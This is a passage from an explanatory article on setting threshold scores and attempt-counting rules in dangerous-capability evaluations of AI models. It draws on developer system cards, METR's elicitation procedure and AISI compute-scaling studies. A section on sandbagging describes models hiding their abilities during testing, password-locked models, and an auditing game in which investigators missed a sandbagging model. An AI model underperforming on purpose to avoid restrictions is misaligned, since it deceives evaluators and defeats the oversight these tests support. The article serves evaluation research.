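# Setting thresholds and repeat-attempt rules in tests of dangerous AI capabilities

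## What a dangerous-capability test decides

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm. These tests usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Developers run them during training and before release, sometimes with outside testers. The results help developers decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards, such as filters on its answers, limits on who may use it, or tighter security around the files that contain it. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on such tests and safeguards, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that itself tests AI models. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, which are descriptions in words of an ability that requires stronger safeguards.

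Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry report, describes tests that range from simple to elaborate. In the simplest, a developer compares a new model with an older one on standard question sets. If the new model scores consistently lower than one that already seemed safe to release, the developer can usually stop testing. More demanding tests check for a particular skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as the laboratory technique that a novice would lack. In the most elaborate, novices work through a simulated part of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare how often each group succeeds.

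### One test, from task to safeguards

Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos 5.1 model before releasing it in September 2026 and published the results in a system card, the technical report that accompanies a release. The tests included two long virology tasks that Anthropic developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science. Each task requires the model to design a complex process for acquiring a pathogen, from beginning to end.

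Before scoring such a task, testers must choose which version of the model to test. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may fail because it declines the task. This failure is spurious because it has an easy general fix and does not show a lack of ability. Anthropic therefore took several of its scores on this group of tests from an earlier snapshot (a version of the model saved at one stage of its training) that lacked the training to refuse. Even this version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, but Anthropic judged the effect too small to change its conclusions.

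Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on the first task and 0.87 on the second. Both scores exceeded 0.80, the level above which Anthropic had decided it would call a result notable. That level is a threshold score, meaning the score on a particular test that testers treat as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold.

The two scores did not automatically trigger any safeguards, and Anthropic considered them alongside other results. The model scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. In a third test, it had to design DNA fragments that would get past gene-synthesis companies' screening. It met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten, while even the lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern requires meeting them for all ten. (Anthropic now doubts that this test is good evidence of whether the designs would work,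 and intends to drop it.) Anthropic concluded that the model may have reached CB-1, its capability threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, and that it would treat the model as if it had. The safeguards for that level include automatic filters that run while the model is in use, controls on who may be exempted from the filters, payments to outsiders who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model.

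Earlier Claude models already had those protections for the same reason, so 0.79 instead of 0.81 would probably have changed nothing in this case. Such a small difference matters much more for the first model in a series to come near the threshold.

### Three things called a threshold

People use the word "threshold" for three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

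The most general threshold is the level of risk that society will accept. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies committed to defining the points at which severe risks would become intolerable unless reduced. Laws have since put figures on the harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarises California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both require companies to deal with catastrophic risks, meaning risks of contributing materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. These figures specify the size of the event but not how probable it may be before the risk becomes unacceptable. Some researchers would combine size and probability into a limit on expected harm.

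A capability threshold describes what a model can do. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold is a typical example. A model meets it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The threshold doesn't include a number, so two careful people could disagree about whether the same model helps "significantly".

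The threshold score applies to a single test. A score of 0.80 on a virology task is a proxy for the sentence about people with basic technical backgrounds, which is itself a proxy for a judgement about how much risk is tolerable.

Test scores are only loosely linked to real-world capability, and capability is only loosely linked to risk. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, includes two results that illustrate the first point. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a trial in which 153 participants did actual laboratory work found that AI had no significant effect on whether they completed the multi-stage procedure. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about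 the models of late 2026, but it shows that results on written and laboratory tasks can differ widely. The risk from a given capability also depends on who has access to the model. Anterola and colleagues account for this in their estimates with a multiplier that rises when a developer publishes the model's files for anyone to copy and modify, and falls when only vetted customers have access.

Policies differ in what their thresholds measure. Anterola and colleagues point out that in cybersecurity, Google DeepMind defines its threshold by additional expected harm at severe scale, while OpenAI defines its own by what the model can do, so a model could reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Policies also often don't state what test score would meet a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version of OpenAI's policy,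 notes that the policy contains no details of the tests. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agrees that Anthropic's next model had not reached CB-2, the higher threshold for novel weapons, but wants to know what number would have led Anthropic to the opposite conclusion.

### Two errors, and why the licensing exam misleads

A test can lead evaluators to judge that a capable model is below the threshold, which is a missed danger, or that an incapable model is above it, which is a false alarm.

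If a test misses a danger, the model stays in use without the protections its abilities call for, and the people harmed are mostly outsiders. If the developer has published the model's files, nobody can take them back. False alarms usually do less harm, but excessive caution has its own effects. After the CB-2 tests, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached that threshold, but it still restricted access to some biology research that has both peaceful and harmful uses, which hinders legitimate researchers. In cybersecurity, restrictions also hinder defenders, who need the same skill to find and repair flaws that attackers need to find and exploit them. Caution also slows development. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that many research workloads at OpenAI were on hold until they could meet a tougher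 security standard, following concern about the hacking ability of a forthcoming model called Astra.

Medical boards and aviation authorities have spent decades on pass marks and resits, but applying their rules to dangerous-capability tests needs care, because a high score on these tests leads to restrictions rather than a licence. Luck does harm in a licensing exam when it lifts an unqualified candidate above the pass mark, and in a dangerous-capability test when it keeps a dangerous model below the threshold.

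| | Lucky success | Lucky failure |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing exam | An unfit person gets a licence: the dangerous error | A fit person has to sit the exam again |
| Dangerous-capability test | The developer restricts a harmless model: a false alarm | A capable model goes without safeguards: a missed danger |

Some familiar intuitions about exams are therefore reversed in dangerous-capability tests. Raising the threshold score makes such a test more lenient, whereas raising the pass mark makes an exam stricter. Limits on resits protect the public from candidates who would eventually pass by chance, but limiting a model's attempts gives the tester fewer chances to find out what it can do.

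These tests also differ from exams because exam candidates want to pass, while a model shows only what its instructions, tools and computing time allow. A developer with a product to sell also has some reason to accept a low score. Elicitation is therefore important. It means using prompts, tools, extra training or more computing time to bring out a model's full ability. METR found commitments on elicitation in seven of the twelve policies.

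One task in Anthropic's tests, supplied by the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, requires the model to study measurements of some RNA sequences, predict the measurements for others, and design new sequences that should score highly. In the basic version, the model had two hours of tool use. In another, it had twenty-four hours, twice the text allowance, and eight graded reports by an earlier model to learn from. With these additions, Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. Neither version gives the single correct measure of the model's ability, so someone has to decide which one the threshold score applies to.

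### What several attempts can show

An attempt is one run of the model on one task, from a fresh start. Models do not produce the same output each time, so a single attempt is weak evidence of what the model can do, and testers usually run several.

The simplest summary is the single-attempt success rate, or pass@1: the share of attempts that succeed. If a model solves a task in 5 attempts out of 100, its pass@1 on that task is 5%. The other common summary is success within k attempts, or pass@k: the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. When the attempts are independent, the chance that one of them fails is 0.95 and the chance that ten in a row fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, about 0.60. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

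1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

So the same model scores 5% by one method and 40% by the other. It would cross a 20% threshold by only one of them, so a score means very little without the rule for counting attempts.

When a task gives a graded score instead of a success or failure, the average over attempts corresponds to pass@1 and the best attempt corresponds to pass@k. Anthropic ran eight attempts on the RNA task and judged the model by its average score. The lower threshold was the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants, and the higher one was the level of the best participant. For predictions over all sequences, the model's average exceeded the lower threshold and also the 90th percentile. One attempt beat the best participant, so the model would have crossed the higher threshold too if Anthropic had judged it by its best attempt.

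### "Not shown to be above" and "ruled out"

Measurement error is how much a score would vary if the same model were tested again with other attempts or tasks. It can be larger than the differences people argue about. Anthropic recently updated its image-based virology questions for newer models. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, but the ranking reversed on the new one, where they scored 0.55 and 0.59. Anthropic treats these differences as meaningless for its decision. The virology tasks are a separate test from these questions, and their error may be smaller, but it would still be rash to conclude much from a margin of 0.01.

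Testers usually express such error as a confidence interval, a range calculated from their results. If they repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals they calculated would contain the true value. Suppose the threshold score is 20% and a model solves 8 of 50 tasks, or 16%. The 95% interval runs from about 8% to about 29%, so the testers can't tell whether the model's true rate is above or below the threshold. If the model instead solved 80 of 500 tasks, its score would still be 16%, but the interval would narrow to roughly 13% to 19.5%. The testers could then conclude, at the 95% confidence level, that the model's true rate on tasks of this kind is below 20%.

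A licensing board has little need to distinguish "not shown to be above the threshold" from "below the threshold", because a candidate who fails to demonstrate competence gets no licence and the public is safe either way. If a dangerous-capability test treats the two as the same, a model can pass just because the test was too small or noisy to show that it was above the threshold. Adding tasks narrows the uncertainty interval, but it doesn't correct for poor elicitation or for tasks that miss what matters. Those errors leave the interval centred on the wrong value, however narrow it is.

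In August 2026, OpenAI publicly distinguished between being unable to rule out a dangerous capability and finding that a model has it. The "Critical" cyber threshold in its policy covers, among other things, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems with no human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes, but it still tightened security and paused internal work that did not meet the new standard. After further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, reported that the model did meet the threshold. If it had not, OpenAI would have paused the work over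 a false alarm. The August announcement rested on internal tests and expert opinion and gave no score or interval, so "cannot rule out" was a qualitative judgement. Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 was also qualitative, relying heavily on weaknesses that experts noticed while working with the model, such as poor strategic judgement and a lack of original ideas.

### Where opinions divide

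People disagree partly about what to measure. Some hold that a test should find the most a model can do, because a determined attacker will look for that. Others hold that it should measure how reliably the model performs under the limits of time, money and skill that real users face. People also disagree about how to use the score. Some would set a threshold in advance and abide by it, as licensing boards do with a pass mark. Others would treat the score as one piece of evidence in an overall judgement. Either view on measurement can be held with either view on decisions, and many people do combine them.

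In practice, the four views differ on three questions. How many attempts should count towards the score? What should a developer do about a near-miss, meaning a score below the threshold by less than the measurement error? Who may repeat a test, and which runs then count?

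## The view that the test should find the most a model can do

On one view, a dangerous-capability test should find the upper limit of a model's ability, or come as close to it as the testers can, because people who use the model later may get more out of it than the evaluator did. After release, many users will look for ways to improve its results and share what works, and programmers will build better software around it. If someone steals the model's files, or the developer publishes them, anyone who has the files can retrain the model as they please. An evaluator has only a few weeks, while these people together have far more time, and some of them have more skill. A first-try score therefore understates what they will eventually get the model to do.

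Success is also stronger evidence than failure. If a model completes a task, and not by luck, then it can do the task, but a failure shows only that the model fails with those instructions and tools. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. By its definition, a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out, and a prompt is reasonable as long as it doesn't supply the ability itself. Telling a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. Nobody can try every reasonable prompt, so it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability.

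A weak test can miss much of what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has a checklist for this work called *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025). It cites research in which better prompts, tools and surrounding software improved models about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

### METR's procedure

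METR published the first full set of instructions for testing on this view in March 2024. It wrote them for tests of whether a model can carry out long computer tasks on its own, though most of the method would suit other tests too. METR wanted a score that reflects what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, without the evaluator having to make all of that improvement first. Besides users and thieves, METR was worried that a developer could adjust a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping most of the underlying ability. Active elicitation makes that trick harder.

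The testers need a practice set of tasks and a separate test set. They begin by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further on chosen examples) so that it follows instructions and uses tools properly. They also give it a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands, see the results and keep track of a long job. If they have several versions of the model or scaffold, they use whichever scores highest. Then they run the practice tasks, look at what went wrong and sort the failures.

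Spurious failures have an easy general fix. They include software bugs, refusals, and the habit of describing a piece of work instead of doing it. METR lists some practical signs that a failure caused by a model's habits is spurious. An attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct the mistake, and the mistake keeps recurring in the same direction, as when a model always underestimates how hard a task is.

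A real failure has no obvious fix. The model may misunderstand a technical concept, or struggle to use information from much earlier in the job. Testers often can't tell whether the problem lies in the model itself or in the lack of a scaffold that nobody has yet worked out how to build.

METR calls a failure a tradeoff when the testers could easily correct it for the task at hand, but doing so might cause problems on other tasks. For example, if a model uses one tool too often, discouraging that tool will hurt its performance on tasks where the tool was the right choice.

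On the practice set, the testers fix or work around the spurious failures and try to reduce the real ones by training the model or improving the scaffold. METR lets them stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure and have either addressed every major type of failure or addressed the top five causes and found that new types keep appearing. A good-faith attempt to reduce the real failures is enough, even if it doesn't succeed.

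The testers then run the test set, where real failures count against the model and spurious ones do not. For each spurious failure, they may fix the problem and rerun the task, patch the problem and let the run continue, or count the run as a success. They may treat a tradeoff the same way or, if they made a reasonable effort to fix the main tradeoffs on the practice set, count it as a failure.

In a companion protocol, METR aimed for an evaluation that a small team could complete in around a month with a few million dollars. The computing budget for each task should be at least twice the cost of paying a person to do it. To judge whether the elicitation was good enough, METR asks whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the score.

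### Sorting one failed run

Suppose a test task is to repair a web server that keeps crashing. A bug in the scaffold cuts off the last line of the instructions, which gives the location of the error logs. The model looks in the wrong place, finds nothing and gives up. The failure is spurious because the bug caused it, so the testers restore the missing line and rerun the task.

This time the model finds a likely cause, writes a repair and submits it without testing it, although it has used only a tenth of its token budget. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and testers count them to measure computing effort.) METR lists this behaviour as spurious too, because a general reminder would correct it. The testers return the run to just before the model submitted its answer, tell the model how much budget remains, ask it to check its work and let it continue.

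Now the model checks every step so thoroughly that it runs out of tokens before it finishes. Telling it to check less would help here but could hurt on tasks where a single mistake ruins the attempt. If the testers had reduced over-checking on the practice tasks but the improvement didn't carry over to this one, they can record a failure. If the model had instead tried its repair, watched it fail and kept misunderstanding how the server uses memory, the failure would be real, and the testers would also record it.

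Counting a run as a success is the easiest way to handle a spurious failure, but it assumes that nothing else would have gone wrong. In this case two more things did go wrong, so if the testers had counted the run as a success when they found the missing line, they would have credited the model with a repair it never completed.

### Informed guesses, and what came after

METR acknowledged that it had not yet run a full evaluation with this method, and had not confirmed by experiment that the types of failure are natural groups or behave as it expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". The little evidence since then suggests that the spurious category included too many failures. One METR researcher estimated roughly, from experience with earlier models, that a small effort would actually fix about half of the failures classed as "spurious".

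Later that year METR tested two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Neither did better than the best public model it had already evaluated, but METR said it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". The models reasoned and planned well, a little work on the scaffold had raised their scores considerably, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable when time ran out. The scores alone would have been reassuring. OpenAI was in a similar position with Astra before it found that the model had reached the Critical threshold.

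METR now claims less for its numbers. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which compares different scaffolds on the same models, reports that METR's paper on time horizons (the length of task that a model can complete) treats the published figures as reasonable lower bounds and notes that proper elicitation can make a very large difference. A lower bound can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but it can't show that the model is still below one.

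Academic work often falls further short of the maximum. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited thousands of papers that evaluate language models and found that the median paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. Among full-text papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether that ability was switched on. They didn't rerun the tests, so they don't know how many conclusions would change. But a low score is poor evidence that a model is safe if the paper doesn't report such settings.

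### Abilities that a model conceals

Low scores can also result from sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. A model might sandbag strategically if it can tell that it is being tested and that a high score would lead to restrictions. A dishonest developer could train it to do so, much as Volkswagen hid the emissions of its cars. Sandbagging could also happen by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that training a model not to refuse openly may lead it to underperform quietly instead. The possibility of sandbagging makes low scores less trustworthy than high ones, because a model can deliberately score below its ability but not above it.

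To test whether elicitation can recover a hidden ability, researchers need models whose hidden ability they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues trained such models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They did this for programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions, criticism of faulty code and a toy problem, then tried to recover the ability by fine-tuning without the password.

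On tasks with long answers, training on a single correct example often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Examples from one area of mathematics also unlocked performance in the others. Examples from a weaker model worked less well, however many were used. They improved the locked model but often left it far below its true level. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

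They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the training rewards the correct ones. This recovered most of the ability in programming and code criticism, provided that the locked model was already getting enough answers right. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a very bad model, so it produced too few correct answers to reward and the method did much worse. This is a problem for dangerous-capability testing because if a model's hidden ability exceeds what any human expert can demonstrate, testers have no good examples to train on and must use reinforcement learning, which is less reliable.

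Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, made the problem harder by adding an opponent. One team prepared five models, two of which secretly underperformed on some tests, and gave several of the models odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead a second team. The second team spent 160 person-hours trying to work out which models were sandbagging by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. The only model it judged fit to deploy, code-named Cedar, was one of the two sandbaggers.

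The investigators then had 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. They identified Cedar as sandbagging but still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because they ran out of time. Later analysis showed that training on one correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. Training on demonstrations of other tasks, on which the models were not sandbagging, did not restore it, and neither did training against refusals.

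Honest models sometimes improved after the same training, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. For the purpose of catching sandbaggers this is a serious defect. It matters much less to someone who wants to know the most that a model can do, because an attacker who can fine-tune the model will get the higher score either way. (Where outsiders can't fine-tune it, the higher score may exaggerate the danger.)

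Both experiments probably overstate how well the method works. In a further test with small models, Greenblatt and colleagues found that unlocking an ability took two to four times as much data when it had been hidden from the start of training as when the lock was added afterwards. Taylor and colleagues had only two sandbagging models in the main game, both built from the same base model, and they warn that a model which hides its ability for reasons of its own might resist elicitation. Still, the results give testers reason to trust a low score after fine-tuning on good demonstrations more than a low score after prompting alone. METR's guidelines also suggest, but do not require, trying the whole evaluation on a password-locked model to see whether the lock changes the final score.

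### What more computing effort brings out

The simplest form of elicitation is to let the model work for longer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same scaffold and far larger token budgets than usual. The models could summarise their earlier work when it grew too long and revise an answer after submitting it. Half of the runs included feedback on whether each answer was correct. Each model had five runs per task under each condition. The table gives the average improvement from the usual budget to the larger one, using the top of the range where usual budgets vary.

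| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 percentage points |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 percentage points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 percentage points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 percentage points |
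| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points on its own scale |

The figure for mathematics is rough because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on the two software tests rises by about 25% when the budget goes from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The table shows only tiny gains in software because the largest of the usual budgets was already enough to achieve most of that improvement. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models levelled off within the small usual budget.

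Cybersecurity provides the strongest evidence for the view. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, an average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, which an ordinary criminal could easily afford. AISI also estimates the length of cyber tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases this estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. If a developer had set its threshold score at eight hours, the budget alone would determine whether such a model crossed it.

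Newer models also gain more from a large token budget than older ones. A limit that was generous two years ago may now cut a model off while it is still making progress, and a test that kept that limit would understate each new model's ability by more than the last.

But the benefit depends on the subject. AISI thinks that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found a gain of 15.5 points when the models got feedback on whether their answers were right, and 8.3 points when they did not. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked, but someone following a written plan for growing a virus has to wait for laboratory results, so bigger budgets may reveal less in biology. None of these tests covers dangerous biology, so this is only an inference, and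 Mythos 5.1 did improve on the RNA task when it had more time and help.

Because of these results, AISI now tests leading models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and reports how the results change as the budget grows. It is also trying to define a minimum informative budget by checking whether a model has stopped solving harder tasks as the budget rises. These methods don't require testers to sort failures by hand, which is the most laborious part of METR's procedure. But they can't replace sorting altogether, because a larger budget won't fix a broken tool or stop a model from sandbagging.

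### Where elicitation ends

One objection to this view is that elicitation has no natural end. Testers can always try another prompt, build another tool or train the model for another week, so nobody can measure the most a model can do. The developer therefore cannot refute a critic who says the testers should have tried harder.

METR concedes that another team trying 100 different strategies might find one that produces a large gain within a week. The evaluators only have to declare that they know of no approach that would predictably produce a large improvement. Ideally, another team then tries to beat their score, and somebody checks years later whether the model was more capable than the evaluators had projected.

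This reply gives testers a place to stop, but the test then measures the most that a competent team knows how to get out of a model, which may be well short of the most it can do. This gap is largest in the case that motivates the view, because once a model's files are public, a hundred teams may well try a hundred strategies. METR's companion protocol therefore has testers adjust the score for the elicitation that may follow. That adjustment amounts to a safety margin and needs its own justification.

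When testers increase only the computing effort, a model's score sometimes stops rising. When AISI first tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on its simulated company networks, performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to rise further. McFadyen and colleagues later examined a newer version on one of those networks, and its progress levelled off within the same limit, at a high but incomplete score. A curve that levels off is better evidence of a ceiling than a single low score, but that ceiling applies only to the scaffold and tools used in the test.

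The objection also holds that counting failures as successes overstates what a model can do. In the earlier example, a model solved 8 of 50 tasks, or 16%. Suppose the testers judge 12 of its failures to be spurious. If they count all 12 as successes, the score becomes 40%. If only half of those failures were fixable, as the METR researcher's rough estimate would suggest, the score should be at most 28%. With a threshold score of 30%, how the testers count those 12 runs determines whether the developer must add safeguards.

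METR acknowledges that its method can overestimate a model's abilities if testers wrongly treat failures as spurious, and underestimate them if testers treat spurious failures as real. To limit overestimates, its guidelines tell testers to drop a task if they have specific evidence that the model memorised the solution, such as long verbatim copying. A surprisingly high score isn't enough on its own. Successes can also be spurious, for example when a bug makes the scoring accept a wrong answer, but METR recommends altering and rerunning the task only if there is a clear bug or if people now find the task much easier than before. It is stricter here than with failures because a developer could lower an unwelcome score by declaring successes spurious. For the same reason, it treats reruns that lower the total score as a sign of gaming.

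These rules deliberately accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangers. That is easy to defend when missing a danger would be far worse and a false alarm leads only to more testing, which METR suggests will often be the right response. It is harder to defend when crossing a threshold immediately restricts legitimate users. Testers could reduce the problem by fixing and rerunning failed runs that could change the test's result, and counting a failed run as a success only when doing so wouldn't change it.

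A test of the most a model can do also has to specify who is using the model. AISI's protocol relates elicitation to different attackers, who vary in their skill at eliciting a model, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. A state laboratory might fine-tune a stolen model and run many copies together, while a novice with a subscription will mostly type questions.

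## The view that the test should measure reliable performance under realistic limits

The opposing view is that a dangerous-capability test should measure how often a model succeeds for a novice with a subscription, working with the time, money and skill that a real attacker would have. Such a user often can't tell whether an answer is right and may suffer serious consequences from acting on a wrong one. A single success after specialists have spent a month improving the model's performance may have little to do with how often the model would succeed for that user.

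CSIS's definition of a dangerous capability supports this view. CSIS calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm. The danger becomes significant when more people can cause the harm, or when they can cause it much faster, more reliably, on a larger scale or with less chance of discovery. By that definition, a single impressive success matters only if it brings a particular attacker closer to causing harm.

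### Ten steps in a row

Most serious attacks take many steps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes the chemical and biological processes that the company tests as prone to failure, often with many bottlenecks. Suppose an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, and the attacker gets each one right 90% of the time with the model's help. If the steps are independent, so that success at one doesn't change the odds at the next, the chance of completing all ten is:

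0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

Suppose an attack takes ten independent steps, all of which must succeed. An attacker who succeeds at each step 90% of the time has a 0.90^10, or about 0.35, chance of completing the attack. At 99% per step, the chance is 0.99^10, or about 0.90. The two attackers would get similar scores in a test of single steps, but over the whole attack the first fails about two times in three and the second about one time in ten.

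Independence is a strong assumption. If one misunderstanding causes all the failures, they cluster in the same runs, and as many as 90% of runs could get through all ten steps. If small flaws in the early steps go unnoticed and make the later steps harder, the chance of completing all ten falls below 35%.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker gets only one try at each step. Suppose instead that the attacker can repeat a failed step once, but only after noticing the failure, and that the second try also works 90% of the time.

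| Share of failures the attacker notices and can repeat | Success per step | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 35% |
| Half | 94.5% | 57% |
| All | 99% | 90% |

If this attacker notices every failure and can retry each step once, they gain as much as they would from using a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes. The multi-step argument is therefore strong only when failures are hard to notice or steps are hard to repeat.

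Retries also help less if the model keeps failing at the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate was roughly 50%, but repeated attempts produced a success on only about two-thirds of the tasks. If it had had a 50% chance on every task, six attempts would have produced at least one success on 98% of them.

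### Mistakes that a novice can't see

Anthropic's tests with human experts provide some evidence on whether attackers would notice failures. The experts found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and yield and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. The model presented optimistic plans, told users that practical obstacles were not a problem, and readily revised the plans when challenged. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more errors, while those who didn't tended to carry them forward. Anthropic also found that the model misses how errors compound over a long programme. A novice following such a plan would be close to the case in the top row of the table.

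The evidence is thin, though. Two of the chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero out of four. Anthropic also suspects that these weaknesses are somewhat worse in the version its experts used, which had not been trained to refuse, than in the finished model.

Even an attacker who notices a failure may be unable to try again. A failed laboratory step can use up weeks of work and scarce materials, and a clumsy intrusion can alert a network's defenders. Standard tests mostly leave out these consequences. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR itself acknowledges that very few of its tasks punish mistakes and few require using a limited resource sparingly. When a task doesn't punish mistakes, a model can make them repeatedly and still get full credit for the final answer.

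### Eight attempts at an RNA task

The RNA task from Dyno Therapeutics shows how much the choice between average and best performance matters. The model is not told what the RNA measurements represent, and Dyno has not published the sequences, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

Anthropic allowed each of the eight attempts one million tokens and a graphics processor for heavy computation, along with the two hours of tool use.

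Mythos 5.1's mean score crossed the lower threshold (the 75th percentile of the human participants) on both prediction and design. Its mean did not cross the higher threshold (the best participant's score) on either task, but its best attempt did on prediction. The same runs therefore support the conclusions that the model typically performs like a strong professional and that it can outperform the best professional in the sample.

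A threshold score designed for one rule doesn't suit the other. Imagine a mediocre model whose attempts vary just as the human scores do, so that each attempt is like picking one of the participants at random. The chance that at least one of eight attempts exceeds the 75th percentile is:

1 − 0.75^8 ≈ 0.90

If the scores follow a bell curve, the mean of the eight attempts would exceed the lower threshold only about 3% of the time. The best attempt would have about a 12% chance of beating the best human, because each of the 65 scores (57 from people and eight from the model) is equally likely to be the highest. Under a best-attempt rule, the lower threshold would therefore usually flag a model that performs no better than the average participant.

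Supporters of this view worry about that kind of false alarm. If every model crosses a threshold, a developer can't use it to identify which models need more protection, and staff get used to explaining the result away. This objection is stronger when a model can cross the threshold by luck alone than when successive models cross it because they are more capable, since in the second case the alarms are correct. A developer that prefers to count the best attempt could also set a higher threshold, or compare the model with the best of eight attempts by each person.

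Averages can mislead too. One brilliant attempt and seven poor ones may have the same mean as eight decent attempts, but the first set is more useful to someone who can recognise the brilliant one. In the RNA task, an attacker could find the best predictions by holding back some of the measured sequences and testing each attempt on them. To find the best new design, the attacker would probably need a laboratory.

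### Whether the model needs the same budget as the humans

Outside reviewers of the system card argued that the RNA task may have understated what Mythos 5.1 can do. They estimated that the human participants had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. One million tokens cost $50, while a scientist in this field earns roughly $150 to $250 an hour, and the participants were told to spend no more than two to three hours. Those figures alone give a ratio of 6 to 15, so the reviewers presumably allowed for other costs, such as the graphics processor. They asked Anthropic to raise the budget, show how the score changes with it, or justify the current limit. They still agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons.

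Whether a comparison on equal budgets is fair depends on the unit used to measure them. The model and the participants had nearly the same allowance in hours, but the participants had much more in dollars. The model may also do more work in an hour, since METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete.

Matching the humans' budget also tests whether the model does better work than a person for the same money, which is what an employer would want to know. The CB-2 threshold concerns a well-resourced team that needs one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Such a team may be unable to hire the specialist at any hourly rate, and it would be unlikely to stop at $50 if spending more on the model helped. Under realistic limits, the model's budget should match what this team could afford. The reviewers were therefore probably right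 that one million tokens is too few, but the team's budget is a better reason for thinking so than the humans' budget.

Anthropic's longer version of the task supplied graded reports from an earlier model as well as more time and tokens, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the larger budget. Anthropic also cautions against comparing those scores with the human ones, because the human participants saw no earlier attempts.

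### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizons build a standard of reliability into the score. METR first estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

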